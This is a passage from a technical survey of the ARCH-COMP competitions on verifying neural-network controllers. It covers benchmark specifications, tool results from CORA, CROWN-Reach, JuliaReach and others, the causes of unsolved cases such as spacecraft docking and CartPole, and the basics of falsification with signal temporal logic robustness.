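| Airplane | 12 | 3 × 100 ReLU | 0.1 s | 20 | remain in a set | behaviour cloning |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 sigmoid | 0.1 s | 30 | avoid a set | copied a known nonlinear controller |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 sigmoid | 0.1 s | 50 | reach and stay | — |
| 2D spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 tanh | 1 s | 40 | obey a nonlinear constraint | reinforcement learning |
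| Navigation, two controllers | 4 | 2 × 64 ReLU with tanh output | 0.2 s | 30 | reach while avoiding | reinforcement learning, standard or adversarial |
| CartPole | 4 | — | 0.02 s | 500 | reach and stay | — |

Most of the networks whose training history is known learned from a conventional controller. Model predictive control, one conventional method, repeatedly computes the best sequence of commands for the near future and applies only the first. Behaviour cloning trains a network to reproduce an expert's commands. For the pendulums and the airplane, the expert was a linear quadratic regulator or its iterative version, which both weigh deviations from the goal against control effort. Only the docking and navigation networks learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning).

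Sasaki and colleagues write that both small TORA controllers in the table have sigmoid hidden layers, but their captions call one "ReLU/tanh". The captions are probably right, since Johnson and colleagues also describe a TORA network that mixes ReLU and tanh. For CartPole, the 2026 report gives the controller's "latency" as 0.02 seconds, which the table uses as the control period.

### Avoiding a set

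Let X₀ be the initial set, T the horizon, and x(t) the state at time t of a run that starts at x(0). The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". A property of avoidance then has the form

∀x(0) ∈ X₀ ∀t ∈ [0, T]: x(t) ∉ U,

where U is the set of unsafe states.

The attitude control benchmark has six state variables, three for the body's rates of rotation (ω₁, ω₂, ω₃) and three for its orientation (ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃). Each starts in a range only 0.01 wide. The unsafe set U is a box, so a state is unsafe only if all six variables lie in given ranges at once, including −0.2 to 0 for ω₁, −0.5 to −0.4 for ω₂ and 0 to 0.2 for ω₃. A tool can therefore prove safety by showing that, in each stretch of time, the whole computed range of at least one variable lies outside its unsafe range. Sasaki and colleagues say the aim is to show that this specification does not hold, which is puzzling because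 three of the four tools proved that it does.

The cruise controller's unsafe set is a condition that links several variables. The gap between the cars has to satisfy

x_lead − x_ego ≥ 10 + 1.4 · v_ego,

where "ego" refers to the following car. The right-hand side is the safe distance, which grows with the following car's speed. The competition reports describe this as a check for a collision, but the property is stricter. At a speed of 30, a gap of 51 already violates it.

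The network can satisfy the property without braking. This follows from the published ranges, although the competition reports do not include the calculation. The smallest initial gap is 90 − 11 = 79 and the largest initial safe distance is 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.28, so every run starts with a margin of at least 26.72. The lead car is slightly faster at first, then brakes at a rate of about 2. If the following car held its speed of 30.2, the gap would still be about 67 after 5 seconds, even from the least favourable start, and would fall to the safe distance only after about 6.6 seconds. A proof therefore shows that the network does not speed up enough to use up the margin, but not that it brakes in time when it has to.

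VerticalCAS is the most unusual benchmark, because its network advises a pilot instead of steering. Its state consists of the other aircraft's altitude relative to one's own (h), one's own climb rate (v), the time τ until the aircraft are no longer horizontally separated, and the last advisory. There are nine possible advisories and nine networks, one for each possible last advisory. Every second, the network that belongs to the last advisory receives h, v and τ and selects the next one. The pilot may then choose from a short list of vertical accelerations, where g is 32.2 feet per second squared:

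- After "clear of conflict": −g/8, 0 or g/8.
- After "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 or more": −g/3, −7g/24 or −g/4.
- After "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 or more": g/4, 7g/24 or g/3.
- After "strengthen descent" to 1,500 or to 2,500: −g/3.
- After "strengthen climb" to 1,500 or to 2,500: g/3.

If an advisory other than "clear of conflict" is repeated and the climb rate already complies with it, the acceleration is zero. The reports give the rates of 1,500 and 2,500 in feet per second, which would be faster than sound. The intended unit is almost certainly feet per minute, because 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second, close to the starting climb rates.

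With an acceleration a, the next second brings

h(k+1) = h(k) − v(k) − a/2 and v(k+1) = v(k) + a.

The other aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet below, and one's own aircraft descends towards it at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The property requires h to stay above 100 or below −100 after each of the next ten seconds. This must hold for every starting state and every sequence of accelerations the pilot is allowed to choose. With three choices per second, there are up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. Tools that cannot handle all of them may use one fixed rule for the pilot's choice instead.

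Under these formulas, the pilot's choice of acceleration can determine whether the property holds. Suppose the aircraft starts 129 feet above the other, descending at 22.5 feet per second, and receives an advisory to climb from the first second on. If the pilot always chooses g/3, the vertical distance shrinks to 105.5 feet after two seconds and then grows. If the pilot always chooses g/4, the distance falls to 97.7 feet after three seconds, which violates the property.

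That violation would not be a near mid-air collision, which also requires the aircraft to be less than 500 feet apart horizontally. τ starts at 25 seconds, so after ten steps the aircraft are still 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation. The property is therefore stricter than necessary during the ten seconds it covers, and it does not cover the moment when the aircraft meet.

### Remaining in a set

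A property of this kind names the permitted states S:

∀x(0) ∈ X₀ ∀t ∈ [0, T]: x(t) ∈ S.

Remaining in S is logically the same as avoiding everything outside S, but when the named set is a box, the two kinds of property require different amounts of precision. A tool can show that a run misses an unsafe box by using whichever variable is easiest to bound, whereas showing that a run remains in a safe box requires bounding every variable that the box restricts, at all times.

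TORA's large controller has to keep all four state variables between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds. They are the cart's position x₁ and speed x₂, and the arm's angle x₃ and rate of rotation x₄:

x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃, x₃' = x₄, x₄' = u.

The network controls only the arm's angular acceleration u, and the arm can change the cart's acceleration by at most 0.1, so the network needs many small pushes to damp the cart's motion without rotating the arm too far or too fast. Because the controller holds each command for a full second, a single command of 1.5 raises x₄ from 0.6, the top of its starting range, to 2.1, which is outside the box.

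The double pendulum starts with both links leaning between 1 and 1.3 radians (57 to 74 degrees) from upright and falling at 1 to 1.3 radians per second. With the controller called "less robust", both angles and both angular velocities must stay between −1.7 and 2 for 1 second. With the "more robust" controller, they must stay between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. Neither property requires the pendulum to ever stand upright. Because the controllers have different control periods, limits and time horizons, the verdicts do not show which controller is better.

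The airplane has twelve state variables: position, velocity, three angles of orientation and three rates of rotation. Its network outputs six commands (three forces and three turning moments), the most of any benchmark in the suite. The physics is highly simplified, with mass, gravity and moments of inertia all equal to 1 and aerodynamic forces included in the commanded forces. The three velocities and the three angles can each start anywhere between 0 and 1. For 2 seconds, the sideways position and the three angles have to stay between −1 and 1, so the angles can start at their upper limit. Sideways speed also leaves little room, because an airplane in level flight with a sideways speed of 1 would drift 2 units in 2 seconds unless the network slowed it down.

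### Reaching a set by a deadline

For a goal set G, the definition contains an "exists":

∀x(0) ∈ X₀ ∃t ∈ [0, T]: x(t) ∈ G.

Runs may reach the goal at different times and may leave it again. For example, with TORA's two small controllers, the cart must at some point within 5 seconds have a position between −0.1 and 0.2 and a velocity between −0.9 and −0.6. While in the goal, the cart moves at a speed of at least 0.6 through a stretch only 0.3 long, so it leaves within half a second. Satisfying the property therefore does not mean that the network has brought the cart to rest.

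The unicycle starts about 10.5 units from the origin and has 10 seconds to get close to it. At a single moment within that time, its two coordinates must be within 0.6 and 0.2 of zero, its heading within 0.06 and its speed within 0.3. The plant's acceleration also includes an unknown error w between −0.0001 and 0.0001, and the property must hold for every such error. The 2026 report does not state whether w may vary during a run. JuliaReach's developers treat it as an unknown constant.

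The order of "for every" and "there is" matters in these properties. Suppose an object moves at speed 1 from a starting point between 0 and 2, and its goal is the stretch from 5 to 6. Every run passes through the goal. But the set of possible positions is always 2 units wide, so there is no single moment when the whole set is inside. A tool that looks for such a moment is trying to prove a stronger property:

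∃t ∈ [0, T] ∀x(0) ∈ X₀: x(t) ∈ G.

Splitting the initial set resolves this. Objects that start between 0 and 1 are all in the goal at time 5, and those that start between 1 and 2 are all in it at time 4. Proving both statements proves the original property.

A goal at a fixed time is stricter still, because the moment is part of the specification:

∀x(0) ∈ X₀: x(T) ∈ G.

In the same example, an object that starts at 0 is in the goal from time 5 to time 6, so it satisfies "reach the goal within 8 seconds" but fails "be in the goal at 8 seconds".

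### Reaching a set and staying there

A quadrotor that briefly passes through the right altitude is of little use, so its benchmark combines arrival with staying. All three position coordinates and all three velocities start between −0.4 and 0.4, and the other six variables start at zero. The altitude has to reach the range from 0.94 to 1.06 and remain there, with a horizon of 5 seconds. The most direct translation is

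∀x(0) ∈ X₀ ∃s ∈ [0, 5] ∀t ∈ [s, 5]: x(t) ∈ G.

This formula is weaker than it looks because s may equal 5, so a run that is inside the range at 5 seconds satisfies it, even if it entered a moment earlier and is about to leave. Read this way, "reach and stay" only requires being in the goal at a fixed time. Requiring a meaningful period of staying would take a latest arrival time, which the 2026 report does not give for the quadrotor. The suite also has no formal language for its properties, so participants receive them as plain text. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a standard format like the one used for standalone networks.

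The single pendulum and CartPole do have a latest time of arrival, T₁, which turns the property into

∀x(0) ∈ X₀ ∀t ∈ [T₁, T₂]: x(t) ∈ G.

The pendulum's angle θ starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright, with a rate of rotation between 0 and 0.2. From 0.5 to 1 second, θ has to be between 0 and 1. With the benchmark's values for mass, length and gravity (which is again 1), the equation of motion is

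θ'' = 2 sin θ + 8u,

where u is the torque from the network. A rough calculation for the least favourable start gives an idea of the task. To bring θ from 1.175 down to 1 in half a second, despite an initial rate of 0.2 in the wrong direction, takes a constant acceleration of −2.2. Gravity contributes about +1.8, so the network has to supply about −4, which corresponds to a torque of −0.5. After that it must neither let the pendulum fall back above 1 nor swing it past upright before the second is over.

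CartPole has a much longer horizon and a tighter goal. The cart's position and the pole's angle start within 0.1 of zero, and the cart's speed and the pole's rate of rotation start within 0.05. From 8 to 10 seconds, the position, angle and rate of rotation must be within 0.001 of zero. The network has to reduce the largest starting deviations in position and angle by a factor of 100 and keep them that small for the last 100 of 500 control steps. The property doesn't limit the cart's speed directly, but a cart that stays within 0.001 of the centre for two seconds cannot move fast for long.

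### Reaching a goal while avoiding an obstacle

The navigation benchmark joins a property over the whole horizon with one at its end:

∀x(0) ∈ X₀: (∀t ∈ [0, 6]: x(t) ∉ U) and x(6) ∈ G.

The robot starts at rest, facing away from the goal, with both coordinates between 2.9 and 3.1. The goal is the square from −0.5 to 0.5 in both coordinates, and the obstacle is the square from 1 to 2, on the line between the start and the goal. The network controls the robot's turning rate and acceleration, each between −1 and 1. The goal restricts only position, so the robot may still be moving when the 6 seconds end.

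Both parts must hold in the same run. A controller fails if it avoids the obstacle by standing still or arrives on time by driving through it.

This benchmark tests whether training can make a network easier to verify. One of its two networks was trained with standard reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights using individual states, and the other was trained on sets of states that represent uncertainty about where the robot is. The networks have the same architecture, task and initial set, so any difference in how hard they are to verify comes from the training.

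### A speed limit that depends on distance

In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft called the deputy approaches a passive one called the chief. The state consists of the deputy's position (s_x, s_y) and velocity (v_x, v_y) relative to the chief. For 40 seconds, the speed has to stay below a limit that falls as the deputy gets closer:

√(v_x² + v_y²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n · √(s_x² + s_y²), with n = 0.001027.

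This limit depends on the state, like the cruise controller's safe distance, but it is not linear. For a given velocity, the constraint forbids a disc of positions around the chief. A deputy with a speed of 0.396, for instance, must be at least 95.4 from the chief. Two permitted states with the same velocity can lie on opposite sides of the disc, with forbidden states between them, so the permitted states do not form a box or any other convex shape.

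Some starting states are very close to the speed limit. Both position coordinates start between 70 and 106, and both velocity components between −0.28 and 0.28, so the highest possible starting speed is √(0.28² + 0.28²) ≈ 0.396. At the nearest corner of the position range, the distance is √(70² + 70²) ≈ 99.0 and the limit is 0.2 + 0.002054 × 99.0 ≈ 0.403, which leaves a margin of only about 0.007. At the farthest corner, the limit is about 0.508 and the margin is about 0.112. The competition reports do not print these margins, which are calculated here from the published ranges.

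A deputy that started at the nearest corner and drifted straight towards the chief at this speed, without firing its thrusters, would exceed the limit after about 11 seconds. The network therefore has to act early, unlike the cruise controller's network. It does not have to dock the deputy. Even the nearest corner is 99 units from the chief, and the deputy can cover only about 16 units in 40 seconds without exceeding the limit, so no run that obeys the limit ends near the chief.

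### What the suite leaves out

None of the twelve properties involves a probability. The initial sets define which starting states are possible, but not how likely each one is. The tool GoTube, which took part in 2024, does report a probability, but it applies to the tool's own verdict. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues explain that GoTube builds its enclosure from samples and guarantees, with a confidence chosen by the user, that the enclosure contains all runs. The property it checks still covers every starting state.

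The controllers also receive the exact state, with no sensor noise, and the only uncertainties during a run are the unicycle's tiny error and the VerticalCAS pilot's choices. Every property covers a fixed time, from 0.4 seconds for one of the double pendulums to 40 seconds for docking. The cruise control property covers 5 seconds, so a controller can satisfy it and still hit the car ahead later.

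## Which benchmarks are solved and what makes the others hard

By 2026, all twelve benchmarks except CartPole and spacecraft docking had a definite answer. In some cases, the answer is that the network fails. The table lists the verdicts that Sasaki and colleagues collected, with computation times in seconds. A dash means the developers reported no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
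|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | verified, 3.2 | verified, 2.9 | verified, 0.1 | verified, 0.5 |
| TORA, large controller | verified, 9.0 | verified, 2.9 | — | verified, 66 |
| TORA, ReLU/tanh controller | verified, 2.4 | verified, 5.9 | verified, 0.04 | verified, 0.1 |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | verified, 4.7 | verified, 7.1 | verified, 0.04 | verified, 0.1 |
| Unicycle | verified, 8.0 | verified, 10.5 | — | verified, 7.1 |
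| VerticalCAS, middle acceleration, descent at 19.5 or 22.5 | verified, up to 0.2 | verified, up to 0.4 | — | verified, under 0.1 |
| VerticalCAS, middle acceleration, descent at 25.5 or 28.5 | falsified, under 0.1 | falsified, under 0.1 | — | falsified, under 0.1 |
| VerticalCAS, worst acceleration, descent at 19.5 | verified, 0.1 | verified, 0.3 | — | — |
| VerticalCAS, worst acceleration, three faster descents | falsified, under 0.1 | falsified, up to 0.2 | — | — |
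| Single pendulum | verified, 4.1 | verified, 0.6 | falsified, 0.03 | verified, 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | unknown, 5.6 | verified, 67 | — | verified, 825 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | falsified, 5.6 | falsified, 1.2 | — | falsified, 0.4 |
| Airplane | falsified, 6.8 | falsified, 6.1 | — | falsified, 1.9 |
| Attitude control | verified, 5.2 | verified, 3.2 | contradictory, 0.9 | verified, 7.2 |
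| Quadrotor | verified, 33 | verified, 3,466 | — | unknown (smaller initial set: verified, 9.5) |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95 | — | — | unknown (smaller initial set: verified, 7.5) |
| Navigation, standard training | verified, 412 | verified, 135 | — | unknown |
| Navigation, trained on sets | verified, 2.3 | verified, 22 | verified, 33 | verified, 7.6 |
| CartPole | smaller initial set only: verified, 227 | unknown, 6.5 | — | — |

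immrax leaves out the hold between readings, so its verdicts concern slightly different systems. On attitude control its results also contradict each other: the list of verdicts has "falsified", but the developers write that they verified the benchmark.

With each controller and each VerticalCAS case counted separately, there are 23 instances. The other three tools together proved 14, refuted seven and left two open. CROWN-Reach settled all 21 by itself, CORA settled 20 and JuliaReach 15. (JuliaReach's developers tried only four of the eight VerticalCAS cases.)

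The running times are at best a rough guide to difficulty. All tools ran on the same server, but they use different programming languages. JuliaReach also processes the pieces of a split set one after another, while CROWN-Reach processes them in parallel. The times also exclude the work of choosing settings for each benchmark. In 2024, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed adding a comparison on unseen problems with no tuning allowed, but CORA's developers still tuned its settings for every benchmark in 2026.

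An "unknown" result may just mean that the tool stopped early. On the double pendulum with the "less robust" controller, CORA stopped after 5.6 seconds. CROWN-Reach proved the property in 67 seconds with 225 pieces, and JuliaReach proved it in 825 seconds with 72 pieces.

### The number of state variables

The quadrotor and the airplane have twelve state variables each, the most in the suite, and CORA settled them in 33 and 7 seconds. Docking has only four variables and is still open. The systems with the most variables are therefore not the hardest, even though halving the range of every variable produces 4,096 pieces for a system with twelve and 16 for one with four.

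The airplane benchmark was easy because its property is false, and a single run that violates the property is enough to show that. In a JuliaReach run that started from the highest value of every variable, the sideways position left its permitted range within seven control steps. The number of variables hardly matters for this kind of check.

The quadrotor's property is true, so it needs a proof for the whole initial set. Six of its twelve variables start within a range, and the other six start at exactly zero. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 pieces, dividing the three position coordinates most finely, and took almost an hour. These coordinates don't appear on the right-hand side of the quadrotor's equations, so they influence the motion only through the network. The splitting was therefore probably needed to tighten the bounds on the network rather than the plant.

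JuliaReach proved the twelve-variable quadrotor's property only for starting values within 0.004 of zero, instead of the full 0.4. That is 1% of the radius in each of six directions, or a trillionth of the volume. CORA proved the property for the full set, probably because its representation of sets preserves more of the relation between state and command.

### The number of control steps

CartPole has 500 control steps, ten times as many as any other benchmark in the suite. CORA proved the CartPole property only after its developers cut the radius of the initial set to 40% of its original value in each of the four dimensions, which leaves about 2.6% of the volume. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" for the full set.

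Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps make the over-approximation too coarse. Suppose, for illustration, that the controller shrinks every deviation by 2% per step, while the tool's approximation widens the computed set by 3%. The computed set then grows by a factor of 0.98 × 1.03 = 1.0094 per step. After 50 steps it is 1.6 times as wide as the initial set, which could still be narrow enough to verify many properties. After 400 steps, when CartPole's goal begins to apply, it is 42 times as wide, although the true set has shrunk to 0.03% of its original width.

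With a slightly more precise tool that widens the set by only 1% per step, the set would shrink by a factor of 60 over the same 400 steps. CartPole requires it to shrink by a factor of 100 in position and angle, so even this tool would fail.

GoTube, the sampling-based tool from 2024, passed CartPole for the full initial set in 40 seconds. Its developers say it does not carry over-approximation errors from one time step to the next. The result is not a proof, because the confidence level was only 90%, but it suggests that the true runs meet the goal and that the problem is the error other tools accumulate along the way.

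CartPole also has the tightest goal in the suite, a band of ±0.001. Its difficulty could come from that goal or from its 500 steps, and the suite has no problem with 500 steps and a loose goal that would show which. Among the other benchmarks, the number of steps is a poor predictor of verification time. JuliaReach needed 0.5 seconds for the cruise controller's 50 steps and 825 seconds for the double pendulum's 20.

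### The size of the initial set

Three results in the table, CORA's on CartPole and JuliaReach's on the quadrotor and docking, depend on a smaller initial set. Such results are more informative than "unknown" because they give some idea of how far a tool is from solving the full problem. Xie and Alanwar measure this by using bisection on the set's width to find the largest initial set that a method can propagate to the end of the horizon. The competition does not measure this systematically, so CORA, for example, may be able to prove CartPole for somewhat more than 40% of each radius.

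The same width can be easy in one region and impossible in another. As the section on reachability explained, a Taylor polynomial is accurate only up to a certain distance d from its centre. Xie and Alanwar calculate this distance for a sigmoid that switches between two modes of control:

d = √(m² + π²τ²).

Here m is the distance between the centre of the set and the switching point, and τ measures how gradual the switch is. For a steep switch with τ = 0.1, d is 0.31 at the switching point and 1.05 at a distance of 1. A set with a radius of 0.5 is therefore too wide for a Taylor polynomial of any degree if it is centred at the switching point, but not if it is centred at a distance of 1.

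A similar limit may affect the double pendulum. Its equations divide by an expression that is zero when the two angles differ by the imaginary number ±0.88i, so d is 0.88 when the angles are equal. The initial set allows differences of up to 0.3, which is within the limit but takes up a good part of it. The way the tools split the set doesn't show whether this matters, because CROWN-Reach divided the angles more finely than the angular velocities and JuliaReach did the opposite.

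### The size of the network

The suite has no two benchmarks with the same plant, property and initial set that differ only in the width or depth of the network, so it cannot isolate the effect of network size.

The TORA cart comes closest, with one controller of 300 neurons and two of 60. JuliaReach split the initial set into 240 pieces for the large network and took 66 seconds, but it needed only 0.1 seconds and no splitting for each of the small ones. CORA was also slower on the large network, though by much less. CROWN-Reach was faster on the large network, taking 2.9 seconds compared with 5.9 and 7.1 for the small ones. The gap was wider for NNV, which took part in 2024. It took 20 seconds for the large network but 282 and 411 seconds for the small ones, whose initial sets it split into 768 and 384 pieces.

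NNV's results probably depend more on the activation functions than on network size. The large network uses ReLU, which NNV can handle exactly with star sets, while the small ones include sigmoid or tanh, which NNV has to approximate. The comparison is also unfair to the large network, because its property covers twice as many control steps, each twice as long, and its initial set is about three times as wide in one variable and five times as wide in the other three.

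Other comparisons have the same weakness, including the one between the unicycle and docking benchmarks. The unicycle's network has 500 neurons in one hidden layer, and three tools proved its property in 7 to 11 seconds. The docking network has 512 neurons, and its property is still open. But the unicycle's initial position can vary by only 0.05 in each direction, while the deputy's can vary by 36. The networks also differ in depth and activation function, so the comparison shows only that having 500 neurons doesn't always prevent a proof.

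CROWN-Reach's developers state that their method for bounding networks can scale to very large ones. This is plausible, since the related tool α,β-CROWN is designed to verify large networks in isolation. But CROWN-Reach computes the plant's motion separately, on CPUs, and a faster analysis of the network wouldn't speed up that step. The competition doesn't test the claim, because all its controllers are small.

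### Training for verification

The navigation benchmark offers the best-controlled comparison in the suite because its two controllers differ only in their training. The next table combines the 2024 and 2026 results.

| Tool (year) | Standard training | Training on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA (2026) | verified in 412 s | verified in 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach (2026) | verified in 135 s, 640 pieces | verified in 22 s, 25 pieces |
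| JuliaReach (2026) | unknown | verified in 7.6 s |
| NNV (2024) | unknown | verified in 1,903 s |
| GoTube (2024), 90% confidence | passed in 5.0 s | passed in 5.0 s |

Every tool that computes an over-approximation did better on the controller trained on sets. CORA was 181 times faster on it and could handle the standard controller only by splitting the initial set recursively. GoTube, which does not compute an over-approximation, needed the same time for both. Training on sets probably helps the other tools by making the network easier to enclose. If the standard controller were worse at the task, GoTube would probably have had more trouble with it too.

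The size of the effect is uncertain, because the benchmark has only one network of each kind. The references for the training method lead to CORA's developers, who may have trained the network in a way that suits their tool. That would fit with the much smaller gain for CROWN-Reach, a factor of six. But JuliaReach and NNV use other representations, and both returned "unknown" without this training and a proof with it.

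The double pendulum also has a "less robust" and a "more robust" controller, but the labels are misleading. Two tools proved that the "less robust" controller satisfies its property, and all three tools that tried the "more robust" one showed that it violates its property. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach found a violation by starting both angles and both angular velocities at their maximum of 1.3. In JuliaReach's run, the violation occurs within eighteen control steps, or 0.36 seconds. CORA's plot of a violating run suggests that the angular velocity of the first link falls below −1.5, which would mean that the controller breaks the limit by swinging the link back towards upright too fast.

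A refuted benchmark can be easy. The three tools took between 0.4 and 5.6 seconds to refute the benchmark for one controller, while the two proofs for the other took 67 and 825 seconds. The verdicts don't show which controller is better, because the two have different limits.

### Why docking is still open

Docking seems to remain unsolved at least partly because its motion is hard to enclose, which a tool has to do whatever the property is. When CORA tried the full problem, its computed set of positions grew out of control. JuliaReach proved the property in 7.5 seconds, but only after its developers had halved the range of starting velocities from ±0.28 to ±0.14. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the property itself, which is the only nonlinear one among the benchmarks, and describe the plant and controller as comparatively simple.

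The thin margin at the start is another possible cause. At the nearest corner of the initial set, the fastest starting speed is only about 0.007 below the limit. The deputy's mass is 12, so an error of 0.06 in each thrust component, held for the one-second control step, adds 0.007 to the speed. Unless the network brakes hard there, that error uses up nearly the whole margin in the first step. A tool that does not split the initial set has to bound the thrust this closely for a 512-neuron network and positions that range over 36 units in each direction.

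Halving the velocities removes this problem. The fastest starting speed falls to 0.198, below the 0.2 that the speed limit permits at any distance from the chief, and the smallest margin rises to 0.205, about 28 times its original value. JuliaReach's proof therefore leaves out the starts that come close to the limit. It also covers only a quarter of the original volume, so the smaller set may also have made the proof easier.

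GoTube's results are more consistent with a thin margin than with accumulated error. It passed CartPole in full but succeeded on docking only after its developers halved the radius of the initial set. Splitting the full initial set and recording which pieces fail would test this more directly. The margin would be the main cause if the failures clustered near the closest positions and the highest speeds, whereas the network or the shape of the property would be more likely if they were spread over the whole set.

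Margin may also explain some of the results on other benchmarks. The cruise controller starts far above its safe distance, and all four tools solved it within 3.2 seconds. The unicycle reaches its goal only at the last moment, and JuliaReach had to split its very small initial set into 21 pieces to be precise enough. Unlike the number of variables or neurons, the margin usually can't be read from the problem description and has to be estimated by simulating the system.

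### What has improved since 2019

In 2019, the three tools verified fewer than two of the five benchmarks on average. Even that average includes two versions with a changed activation function, which one tool needed. Eight different tools took part between 2020 and 2023.

The 2022 and 2023 results can be compared directly because the benchmarks and specifications stayed the same. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2023) report in *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* that two of the three tools verified more instances than a year earlier. The tools also ran on shared hardware for the first time, which makes run times since then easier to compare.

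The 2024 edition added two benchmarks and changed three of the older specifications. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say the changes make the benchmarks more challenging. One change narrowed the range of the single pendulum's starting angles. A smaller initial set can make a benchmark harder if it turns a false property into a true one, because a tool then has to prove the property for every starting state instead of finding one run that violates it.

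CROWN-Reach entered for the first time that year and settled 21 of the 23 instances, all except CartPole and docking. It settled the same 21 in 2026, so the list of instances with a definite answer has not grown in two years.

Some individual tools have caught up since 2024. CORA could not verify the standard navigation controller then but can now, and its time for the quadrotor fell from 215 to 33 seconds. It also seems to handle a larger initial set on CartPole, since the plot of its 2024 result covers positions from only about −0.02 to 0, while the 2026 set covers −0.04 to 0.04.

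*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 results as comparable to those from 2024, with CORA and NNV slightly faster on some benchmarks. For 2026, Sasaki and colleagues report essentially the same verdicts from the four returning tools and single out JuliaReach for its speed. The next table adds JuliaReach's 2024 times to the comparison.

| JuliaReach's time in seconds | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
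|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, large controller | 184 | 232 | 66 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 1,520 | about 2,400 | 825 |
| Single pendulum | 14 | 11 | 4 |
| Unicycle | 37 | 16 | 7 |

Part of JuliaReach's speedup only recovers speed it had lost when changes to the Julia compiler slowed the old code. The developers then rewrote the libraries for Taylor models. On the double pendulum, JuliaReach was 2.9 times faster than in 2025 but only 1.8 times faster than in 2024. It was slower than in 2024 on attitude control (7.2 seconds, up from 4.5) and on the navigation controller trained on sets (7.6 seconds, up from 4.5).

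Faster code alone does not settle a property that is "unknown" because the computed set is too wide. JuliaReach used the same precision settings and numbers of pieces in 2026 as in 2024 on the benchmarks in this table, so its sets were probably almost as wide as before. To settle such properties, its developers would have to use the time they save for more pieces or higher precision. CROWN-Reach also kept its numbers of pieces, and its time for the quadrotor changed by less than a second in two years.

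### How small the systems still are

None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The airplane benchmark's controller has the most inputs and outputs connecting it to its plant, with 12 inputs and 6 outputs. Sasaki and colleagues call these architectures "fairly simple" and note that tools can analyse some much larger networks in isolation. They expect harder benchmarks to help drive tool development, and suggest larger networks, richer plant dynamics and more demanding specifications.

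Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had similar plans for the suite in 2024, but the 2026 edition contains none of the additions they considered. They wanted to include plants that switch between equations of motion, as a walking robot does when its foot touches the ground. They expected this combination of continuous motion and sudden changes to be very difficult for current tools. They also considered neural ordinary differential equations, in which a network describes the rate of change of the state, and further variants of ReLU.

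## Searching for failures by simulation

Falsification tools only simulate runs and check each one for failures, so unlike reachability tools, they don't need the plant's equations or the network's weights. They can also test models that would be too complicated to enclose in a reachable set. ARCH-COMP's falsification category began in 2017.

### Scoring a run

Falsification tools give each run a number, called its robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies the property and negative if the run violates it. The size of the number measures by how much, so a tool can distinguish a run that nearly violated the property from one that satisfied it easily.

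To compute it, a tool needs the property in a formal language, usually signal temporal logic (STL). STL formulas start from comparisons such as "pressure ≤ 87.5" and join them with "not", "and", "or" and operators for time. G[a,b] φ means that φ holds at every moment from a to b seconds from now, and F[a,b] φ means that it holds at some moment in that period. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard rules for robustness:

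- For a comparison, take the distance to the limit, with a minus sign if the signal is on the wrong side.
- For "not φ", reverse the sign of φ's robustness.
- For "φ and ψ", take the smaller of the two values. For "φ or ψ", take the larger.
- For G[a,b] φ, take the smallest value that φ has in the period. For F[a,b] φ, take the largest.

(A further operator, "until", requires φ to hold until ψ becomes true. Its robustness combines the same minima and maxima.)

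One of the competition's models is a steam condenser whose pressure has to stay between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 seconds:

G[30,35] (87 ≤ pressure and pressure ≤ 87.5).

The robustness is the smallest value that either pressure − 87 or 87.5 − pressure takes in those five seconds. If the pressure in a run ranges from 87.10 to 87.42, it stays at least 0.10 above the lower limit and 0.08 below the upper one, so the run scores +0.08. A run whose pressure peaks at 87.53 scores −0.03 and is a counterexample. The pressure in the first 30 seconds does not affect the score.

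Robustness can be a poor guide when a property mixes signals of different sizes, which is known as the scale problem. A requirement for the competition's automatic gearbox states that if the engine speed stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. "If A then B" means "not A or B", so the robustness is the larger of two numbers: the peak engine speed minus 3,000, and 35 minus the peak car speed. If the engine speed peaks at 3,400 and the car's speed at 20, these numbers are 400 and 15, so the robustness is 400. Raising the car's peak speed to 30 would bring the run closer to a violation, but the robustness would still be 400.

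Signals that take only a few values cause a different problem. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found that for requirements about which gear is engaged, the robustness stays at fixed levels such as 0.5. A slight change to the input then leaves the score the same, so the score doesn't show whether the search is moving in the right direction.

### The search loop

Falsification becomes an optimisation problem once every run has a robustness score. The tool searches for the starting state and input signal with the lowest score, and it can stop as soon as it finds a negative one. An input signal could take infinitely many shapes, so the tool describes it by its values at a few control points and fills in the rest by a fixed rule. It chooses these values, simulates the run, computes the score, and uses the result to choose the next values.

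AT1, a simple gearbox requirement, illustrates one turn of the loop. The car must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. In the version that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested, an input consists of ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake, spread over 50 seconds. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6 within the 20 seconds, which scores about +0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, which violates the requirement and scores about −0.2.

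The simplest strategy is to pick every input at random, without using the scores, and the competition includes it as a baseline. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes eight tools designed to do better.

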